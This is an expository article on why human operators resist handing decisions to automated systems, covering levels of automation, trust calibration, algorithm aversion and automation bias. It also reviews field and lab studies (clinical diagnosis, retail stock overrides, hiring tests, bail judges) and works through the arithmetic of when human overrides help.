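# Human reluctance to hand control to automated systems, and how organisations have overridden it

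## What it means to hand over control

Automation is technology that does work a person would otherwise do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This includes an autopilot, a program that orders stock for a shop and a computer that recommends a drug dose. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term "operator" for the person who does or supervises the task. An operator can be a pilot, a judge or a clerk as well as someone at a control panel.

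Operators have often refused to give automated systems control, even when the systems did the job better than they did. They switch the system off, ignore its output or keep doing the work by hand. Employers and regulators have responded by redesigning the system, writing rules about whose decision prevails, setting quotas for its use and punishing people who fall short, and sometimes removing the controls operators could use to intervene. In other cases the operators were right to refuse, because the system did worse than they did, either overall or on the cases that mattered most.

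### Advice and authority

An invented example can explain most of the terms. A grocery shop installs a program that forecasts sales and works out each evening how much of each product to order. Tonight it calculates 60 litres of milk. Head office can connect that figure to the order the supplier receives in four ways.

The program may only suggest how much milk to order. The manager sees "60 litres", but nothing goes to the supplier until she enters an order herself. If she goes home early without ordering, no milk arrives in the morning.

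The program may act unless someone stops it. It shows the figure at six o'clock and sends the order at seven unless she changes or cancels it first, so the milk still arrives if she goes home early.

The system may place the order at once and report it to her afterwards. She can still ring the supplier or mark down the surplus, but by then she is correcting a decision that has already taken effect.

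Or the program may place orders that nobody in the shop can stop. The supplier takes orders only from the program, and the manager's screen has no field for entering a different number.

The four shops differ in who holds authority, meaning the power to decide what happens, not just to advise. The forecast could be equally good or bad in all of them. An override is an operator's decision to replace the system's output or action with their own, as when the manager types 90 litres because she knows of a street fair on Saturday. Adherence is the share of a system's recommendations that operators carry out as given. If the program recommends quantities for 200 products and she leaves 170 of them unchanged, adherence is 85 per cent.

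That percentage means something different in each shop. Where the program only suggests, 85 per cent means she took some action to agree 170 times. Where it acts unless she stops it, doing nothing counts as agreement, even on evenings when she never looked at the screen. Where she cannot intervene, adherence is 100 per cent whatever she thinks.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for grading such arrangements comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulator arms on the sea floor, and proposed ten levels, from a person who works unaided to a machine that works alone. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table below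 paraphrases a later wording of the scale from *Automation* (2003), a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, and adds the shop.

| Level | What the system does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager counts the shelves and orders by hand |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | The screen lists all the quantities she could order |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The screen shows three quantities for milk |
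| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows 60 litres |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | The order goes when she presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The order goes at seven unless she cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The order goes, and a report follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | The order goes, and she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the system's own criteria call for it | The order goes, and only unusual orders produce a report |
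| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The order goes, and she has no part in it |

Authority shifts between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the system can act without the operator doing anything. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told. This is a weakness in the scale, since it combines the operator's power and the operator's information in a single ranking. It has no level for a manager who receives a full report every morning but can't change anything in it. She belongs nearest to level 10, although she is better informed than an operator at level 8.

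Critics also complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the original report never set out to give any. Others have since drawn guidance from the scale. The FAA standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred course, which is level 4. This limit sensibly protects against a machine that is wrong, but it helps less when taking even a few seconds to consult a person is dangerous.

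In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the shop, the tills and shelf scanners gather the counts, the forecasting program analyses them, a person or program chooses a quantity, and the order goes out. A shop can automate the counting and forecasting almost completely and still let the manager choose the quantity. Many disputes about "the system" concern only some of these stages. A manager who rejects the program's orders, for example, may be content with its stock count.

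People hand over authority when they let a system decide or act, but automating the earlier stages can also limit their control. If the software hides slow-selling products from the manager's screen, she keeps full authority, but only over the products she can still see. Under the FAA standard, this kind of filtering is information automation, and designers should show the user when data are incomplete, missing or unreliable.

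Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale more fundamentally. On that scale, every gain in automation is a loss of human control, whereas he puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a great deal of both. In the shop, for example, the manager could set a spending ceiling and a maximum for fresh fish, and the program could then run every order within those limits without her help. She would have more control over her stock than when she typed 200 numbers a night. This seems right as an account of good design, but the older question remains. When the program's figure for tonight's milk is 60 and hers is 90, only one can go to the supplier, and a rule or a button must determine which.

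The term "handover" also implies that control passes entirely from one party to the other, which engineers call traded control. In shared control, both work on the same task at once, as when a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn the same steering wheel. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses the debate between the two approaches for cars.

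A system's official level of automation may also differ from its level in use, a problem no scale can fix. In *Automation in Organizations*, a paper for NASA and the US Air Force, Dieterly (1981) argued that the degree of automation depends on who is judging it. The manufacturer of an aircraft with an autopilot may call it automated, while a pilot who uses the autopilot only in extreme emergencies would not. He cited an experiment by Topmiller in which engineering psychologists and design engineers rated the same kind of equipment using different ideas of what "level of automation" meant. A system can also be more automated in use than its official level suggests. For example, a manager who presses "approve" 200 times a night without reading is officially at level 5 but effectively close to level 7.

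### Use, disuse, misuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is when the operator voluntarily switches a system on or off. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Misuse, which doesn't imply malice, is relying on it too much, which leads people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it.

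Lee and See give real examples of the operator's two failures, misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the machinery's potential benefits.

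Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of them to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the shop's freezer fails on one day in a thousand, and its alarm catches 99 per cent of failures but also sounds on 1 per cent of good days. In 100,000 days, the 100 failures produce 99 true alarms and the 99,900 good days produce 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. A manager who stops running to the freezer has correctly learned that most of its alarms are false, even though the alarm is very accurate by the usual measures. The FAA standard recommends telling users in advance that such false alarms are inevitable when the event is rare.

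According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can produce both misuse and disuse. It leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Head office installs the ordering program, cuts the hour the manager used to spend walking the aisles, and still expects her to catch the program's mistakes. She may then approve every order because she has no time to check, or distrust them all because she can no longer see where the numbers come from. An investigator who looks only at her behaviour will record misuse or disuse and overlook the head office decisions that caused it.

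A person can also go wrong before trust or distrust comes into it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats each case as a choice between an automated method and a manual one. Its sources of error include that an operator may not realise both are available, or may misjudge the value of each. Framing use as a choice shows that "under-use" presupposes a right amount of use, which the four words tend to hide. Nobody can diagnose disuse from a low adherence figure alone, because a sensible operator working with a poor system would produce the same figure.

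### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and although it often accompanies trust, either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A manager whose bonus depends on following the system, meanwhile, will send orders she believes are wrong. An organisation can therefore change whether operators rely on a system without changing how much they trust it.

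For Lee and See, the aim is calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capability, tends to lead to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of it, tends to lead to disuse. Calibration is not the same as caution. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others. One condition of one experiment is weak evidence, but the result fits other research in their review, which found that people inclined to trust others are no more gullible than the rest and may judge trustworthiness better.

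Whether calibration helps in practice depends on two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right part of the system at the right time. Suppose the program's forecast is nearly always good for milk and poor for strawberries. A manager who half-trusts it on both may be about right on average, but she will change good milk orders and approve bad strawberry orders.

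Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can be based on: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). The manager might look at last month's waste, learn that the forecast uses last year's sales by weekday, or ask whether head office bought the program to cut waste or to cut staff. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust based on an understanding of motives is sturdier than trust based on performance alone. However, that research concerned relationships between people, and it is less certain to apply to software.

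Another limit of calibration is that it compares trust with the system's capability, whereas a handover decision depends on comparing the system with the operator. A program that is right 70 per cent of the time deserves only moderate trust, but it should still get the job if the manager is right 60 per cent of the time on the same products and no better option is available.

### The two errors

An operator can reject a system that is right or follow one that is wrong. The first error is known as algorithm aversion (preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better) and the second as automation bias (following a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong). Each has its own large literature, but the two need to be counted together because most measures that reduce one make the other more likely.

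Suppose that, in the example of the 200 orders, the program's figure is better for 160 products and the manager's own figure is better for the other 40. Two managers each override 30 orders. One chooses well, and 25 of her overrides are for products where her figure is better. The other chooses more or less at random, and only 4 of hers are. The last row shows a shop where nobody can override the program.

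| | Adherence | Good orders rejected | Bad orders obeyed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who picks well | 85% | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Manager who picks badly | 85% | 26 | 36 | 62 |
| No override possible | 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Taking away the power to override doubles the errors in one shop and cuts them by about a third in the other. The adherence figure is the same for both managers, so you can't tell from it which shop is which. Every error also counts equally in these invented numbers, but real errors vary in seriousness, and a single rare mistake may outweigh a year of small improvements.

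The order of steps in a handover matters. The organisation first has to find out whether the system does better than its operators, and on which cases. Next it has to learn why the operators refuse to hand over control, since a complaint about false alarms calls for a different remedy from a fear of losing one's job. It needs both answers before it can sensibly choose whether to redesign the system so that people accept it, write a rule on whose decision prevails, impose quotas backed by monitoring and penalties, or remove the power to intervene. Afterwards it has to check whether the remaining human supervision is effective, because people who once did the task now mostly watch it, and an override button that nobody has tested in practice may not protect anyone.

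## Finding out whether the system does better, and on which cases

An organisation considering a handover needs three results on the same kind of case: how well its operators do alone, how well the system does alone, and how well the two do together when operators can override the system. Many trials produce only two of these. If the grocery shop installs its ordering program and waste falls, head office learns that the manager does better with the program than without it, but not whether her overrides improve on the program's orders, because the program has never ordered alone.

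Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two comparisons separate names. "Human augmentation" means that a person with the system does better than the person alone. "Human-AI synergy" means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the system alone. Without synergy, the organisation would do at least as well by leaving the task to the person or the system alone, whichever does better, though Vaccaro and colleagues note that there may be legal, ethical or safety reasons not to automate fully.

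A recommendation changes the decisions of people who see it, so a fair test has to measure operators' decisions without it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Operators can record their own decision before they see the system's, or the test can use cases decided before the system arrived.

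Operators can misjudge whether a system helps them, so its effect has to be measured. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a randomised experiment from 2025 in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that they had saved time.

### Clinical and mechanical prediction

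Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before most organisations had computers. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on the subject, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information and reaches a judgement, while mechanical prediction combines the information using a fixed rule, so the same facts always produce the same answer. The rule can be a computer program or a points score on a sheet of paper.

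*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) describes an early test in a working hospital in Leeds. The researchers ran a computer program alongside the doctors on 304 unselected patients with sudden abdominal pain, while the patients were still under care. The program's diagnosis was right for 91.8 per cent of patients, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

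The program was right about roughly 279 patients and the doctors about 242. The program did better overall, but these totals don't show whether the doctors should have made the final decision. The program was wrong about 25 patients, and the two accuracy figures are compatible with the doctors having been right about all 25 or none. If they were right about all of them, a doctor who knew exactly when to overrule the program could have diagnosed every patient correctly. If they were right about none, every override in favour of the doctor's own diagnosis would have been useless or harmful. To find out, a hospital has to count, case by case, which was right when the program and the doctors disagreed. De Dombal and colleagues expected the program to be of practical value in only a small percentage of cases.

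The doctors' accuracy also changed while they used the program. In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) tried a simpler version with staff who hadn't used the first one. After a two-month learning period, it was again more accurate than unaided clinicians. But the clinicians' unaided accuracy rose from 73 to 84 per cent over the first five months of use, and fell back towards its earlier level when they stopped receiving the computer's feedback. A hospital that measured its doctors in the fifth month might have concluded that they had nearly caught up with the program and no longer needed it, but removing it would have undone much of their improvement.

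### Broken legs and car parts

Meehl also gave a well-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Researchers now call a case a "broken-leg case" when a person knows a decisive fact that is too rare for the formula to include. "Private information" is the broader term for facts about a case that the operator has and the system lacks, such as the street fair that leads the shop manager to order 90 litres of milk.

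The broken-leg argument shows that some overrides are right, but not how many, because operators can also mistake an ordinary case for an exception. The cleanest way to find out is to let operators override the system as usual, then ignore a random selection of their overrides.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial of this kind at an American car-parts retailer. The company had a program that forecast demand for each part in each shop and flagged weak sellers for removal. Its buyers rejected more than half of those recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer wanted to know whether the buyers rejected them out of pride or because they had information the program lacked. For 12 months, it carried out the buyers' overrides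 for more than 30,000 products in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random.

Overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. The buyers lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

A plausible reason for the split is that a new part has no sales history for a program to learn from, but buyers can ask their suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from the dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. Those manufacturers therefore know which parts are failing before an independent retailer has sold any. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time. The buyers had private information about only a small part of the range, but they overrode the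 system across the whole range.

A second experiment, at a spare-parts chain, had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to make stocking decisions. This raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with automation alone. Merchants in the first trial could reject the program's decision, while those in the second could only correct one of the figures behind it. No experiment compared these two arrangements directly, and the trials also covered different decisions and products, so the results don't establish that correcting inputs is better.

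The gains in the second trial were very uneven. According to the web appendix, the tenth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for about two-thirds of the total benefit, and the top fifth for 97 per cent. In part of the lower-margin range, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts of about four in five established products whether the margin was high or low, so they spent much of their effort on products where there was little to gain.

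Other evidence on forecasting is also mixed. Goodwin and De Baets's *Forecast value added in demand planning* analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Manual adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, particularly when the change was large. A company could respond, for instance, by asking its forecasters for a reason only when they raise a figure.

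### Hiring against the test

Few employers will ignore their managers' decisions at random for a year, but Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, devised a way to judge overrides from ordinary personnel records. They studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, roughly like call-centre work or data entry. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone.

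The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker spent the first few weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 per cent, so the scores contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager went against the test. They counted an "exception" for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower scorer but not the higher scorer. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. She has hired that yellow over eight greens, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so her exception rate is 8 out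 of 30, or 27 per cent. The actual average exception rate was 22 per cent.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average went with stays 6 to 7 per cent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

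This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, partly because the records didn't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter service in return for faster work, because exceptions weren't associated with higher output in the firms that recorded output per hour.

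Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying the finding to skilled or complex work, where a manager's private impressions may be worth more. They also note that these managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Such a manager rarely sees how her exceptions turn out, so she has little chance to learn which of her hunches are good.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing managers who often overrule the test with those who seldom do avoids a problem that affects most other ways of judging overrides, which is that nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the choices that someone made.

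Suppose, for example, that a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants on bail, and that both would release the same 70. The judge also releases ten people whom the algorithm would have detained, and detains ten whom it would have released. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 12 later miss a court date or commit a new offence, including four of the ten the algorithm would have detained. The algorithm would therefore have had eight failures among the 70, plus an unknown number among the ten people the judge detained, who had no opportunity to fail because they were in jail. Its total could be anything from 8 to 18, so the judge's 12 could be better or worse.

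The shop has a milder version of the problem. If the manager orders 90 litres instead of 60 and sells 85, head office can work out that 60 would have been too few. If she orders 40 instead of 60 and sells out, nobody knows how much more she could have sold.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and often overrode the recommendation. If the study had simply assumed the best or the worst about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, a range too wide to be useful.

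Their solution relies on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released more of them than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict judge releases 70 per cent of the defendants whose risk score is below some cut-off, and that 10 per cent of those released offend or fail to appear. For a moderate judge the figures are 80 and 12 per cent, and for a lenient one 90 and 14 per cent. If the trend continues, releasing everyone below the cut-off, as the algorithm would, gives an estimated rate of 16 per cent, which includes the people whom real judges detained.

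The comparison also has to allow for strictness, because a judge who releases very few people may have a low failure rate for that reason alone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at a cut-off that released the same share of defendants. The effect of a judge's discretion is her failure rate among the people she released minus the algorithm's estimated failure rate at the same release rate. A positive number means that she chose worse than the algorithm would have.

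On average it was 2.4 percentage points, a 15 per cent increase in failures. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on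 release.

These results depend on the estimated line being right and on the judges having a single legitimate aim. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line differently or used other definitions of failure. The second condition is easier to meet for bail than for most decisions, because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. A judge passing sentence may have several aims, and an override that looks like a bad prediction may reflect one of the others.

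Stronger pressure to follow the algorithm didn't make decisions noticeably better. A later paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

Selective labels can also keep an operator from learning whether the system deserves her trust. If she checks only the outputs she doubts and blocks them all, she won't find out how often they would have been right. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical paper by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people supervising a machine may never discover that it is better than they are. To find out, an organisation has to let some disputed outputs go ahead in cases where a mistake would do little harm.

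### What experiments on combinations show

The retailer, the hiring firms and the court are only three settings. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

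People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. A manager who looks only at the first comparison will miss that loss.

When people did better alone than the AI did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better alone, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is the usual arrangement when an organisation keeps an override.

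Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits both examples. If it is right, it is a problem for handovers, because operators are likely to be worst at choosing when to override the system in the tasks where it outperforms them.

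Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so an organisation can't use most of this research to decide whether to keep the human decision. The shortfall of 0.35 comes from 54 experiments that may not be typical. AI programs also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The close match with the earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies, is some reassurance.

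Both reviews average over very different tasks, so neither can settle a particular case. In the earlier one, the losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination of people and AI did slightly better, but the gain was too small to rule out chance. The newer review found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which suggests that organisations have options besides keeping or removing a human veto.

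### When overrides help

For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows whether overrides reduce the number of errors. Call the system's error rate p. Let c be the share of its errors that the operator catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. In N decisions the system makes p × N errors, and she mends p × c × N of them. It is right in the other (1 − p) × N, and she turns (1 − p) × w × N of those into errors. Overrides therefore help only if

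p × c > (1 − p) × w

An operator can catch half of a system's errors, rarely override it wrongly, and still make the results worse. If the system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 10 of them. But if she also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 20 errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 30.

She does badly because correct outputs far outnumber errors. Dividing both sides of the inequality by p × w gives c / w > (1 − p) / p. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 49, so she has to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Her ratio is 25. If the system were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would only have to exceed 9, and the same habits would fix 50 errors and introduce 18. An operator whose overrides were valuable when the system was new can therefore start to introduce more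 errors than she fixes as the system improves, even if her skill stays the same.

For a yes-or-no decision, the same condition is that more than half of the overrides are right, because each one either corrects an error or introduces one. In the example, 10 out of about 30 are right. Where the organisation can see how each case turned out, it can count the correct overrides directly. Where overrides hide the outcome, it needs a trial like the retailer's, or a test in which it plants known errors and counts how many the operator catches.

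A single overall error rate can mislead, as the car-parts buyers showed. Suppose the 1,000 decisions consist of 900 routine cases, in which the system makes 9 errors, and 100 cases of a new kind, in which it makes 11. The overall error rate is still 2 per cent, and the operator works the same way on both groups.

| | Errors in 900 routine cases | Errors in 100 new cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
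| No overrides | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Overrides allowed everywhere | 22.3 | 7.3 | 29.6 |
| Overrides allowed only in new cases | 9 | 7.3 | 16.3 |

If the organisation judged this operator only on her overall record, it would take away her power to override and miss the best arrangement. To find that arrangement, it has to sort cases by something it knows in advance, such as how long a product has been on sale. Sorting them afterwards by who turned out to be right would make any operator look useful.

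Quantities need a different test, because an override can move a forecast in the right direction and still go too far. Kesavan and colleagues derive one in their web appendix. Let e be the system's error (its forecast minus true demand) and h the change the merchant makes. If the changes leave the average forecast about the same, they reduce the typical error only when the covariance of e and h is below minus half the variance of h. Merchants therefore have to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, consistently enough to outweigh the noise their changes add. At the spare-parts chain the covariance was about −2,065, well below the required −1,181, so the merchants met the condition. The condition also implies that merchants with real private information can still make forecasts worse if they make many other changes for no good reason.

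Both tests give equal weight to errors of the same size. If a missed error does harm L and a needless override does harm K, the condition for a yes-or-no decision becomes p × c × L > (1 − p) × w × K. In the example with 1,000 decisions, overrides break even when a missed error does about twice as much harm as a needless override. If the system approves loads for a crane, a missed error can drop a load while a needless override only delays a lift, so the operator is well worth keeping despite adding ten errors to the count.

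## Why operators refuse

The car-parts retailer's trial showed where its buyers' overrides lost money, but not why the buyers made them. A buyer might have stopped trusting the program after one bad recommendation, or might object to taking instructions from a computer at all. He might expect his boss to blame him for the program's mistakes, or fear losing his job to it. Sometimes the main obstacle is the work around a task rather than the operators, because that work has to change before a system can take over the task.

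### Harsher judgement of a machine's errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They forecast how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

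The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and how those students had done. Another made its own 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result. The choice covered all ten, so nobody could overrule the model case by case.

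Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting model perform were less likely to bet on it, although doing so would have earned them more, an average of $1.78 rather than $1.38. The same happened when the task was ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the model did better for 610 of them. Yet those 741 were among the least likely to choose the model. Even among only those who saw the model do better, the drop in willingness to choose it was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

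Participants judged their own errors more accurately than the model's. In the largest study, people who saw both sets of forecasts were wrong by 8.3 ranks on average, and the model by 4.4. They estimated their own average error almost exactly, at 8.3, but put the model's at 6.5. They recognised that the model was better, but overestimated its average error by about half.

Part of the reaction may have come from expecting too much. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only six. They expected to place 17 themselves and managed two. After watching both, people lowered their estimates by about the same proportion, to 16 for the model and nine for themselves. But disappointed hopes of perfection can't explain all of it, because among people who thought the model more likely than they were to be perfect, 63 per cent of those who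 hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

Participants also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a model will keep making errors that a person would learn to avoid. That is a reasonable belief about a formula that nobody updates, but these participants didn't improve either. In the second study, all 206 made 15 forecasts with feedback, and their average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's stayed at 22.6.

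### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave people advice and measured how far it moved them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the shop manager first thinks of ordering 90 litres of milk, sees that the program recommends 60 and settles on 75, she has closed 15 litres of the 30-litre gap, so the weight she gives its advice is 50 per cent. If she ignores the program, the weight is zero.

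In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average of several hundred earlier guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the advice came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. On average, the first group moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice and the second group 45 per cent. People also relied less on advice described as human when they forecast the chart positions of songs (21 against 37 per cent) and guessed how much one person would like another on a date (26 against 38 per cent). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice.

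The findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and before Dietvorst's participants saw any results, they too either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing any results, and 88 per cent bet on the model when the alternative was another participant, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was themselves. So part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own judgement, which people also favour over other people's advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies people chose between the model and a stranger, and they were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform.

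The two sides also judge people's use of algorithms by different standards. In another of Logg's experiments, the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person picked from the same 314. To be accurate, participants should have given the average a weight of 100 per cent and the single person's guess about 50 per cent. They gave the algorithm 34 per cent and the person 24. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but their use of the algorithm was further from the ideal.

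Expertise also affected how people used advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 professionals in American national security and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's, whereas the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. However, this comparison rests on three forecasts, and for one of them the advice gave a 12 per cent chance to an event that then happened.

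Working operators are among the people least likely to accept a system, because they see its errors every day, compare it with their own judgement rather than a stranger's, and have experience that makes them discount advice in general. Logg's volunteers are more like new recruits, or staff at a sales demonstration. An organisation that measures enthusiasm at the demonstration may therefore overestimate how often staff will follow the system three months later. However, Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

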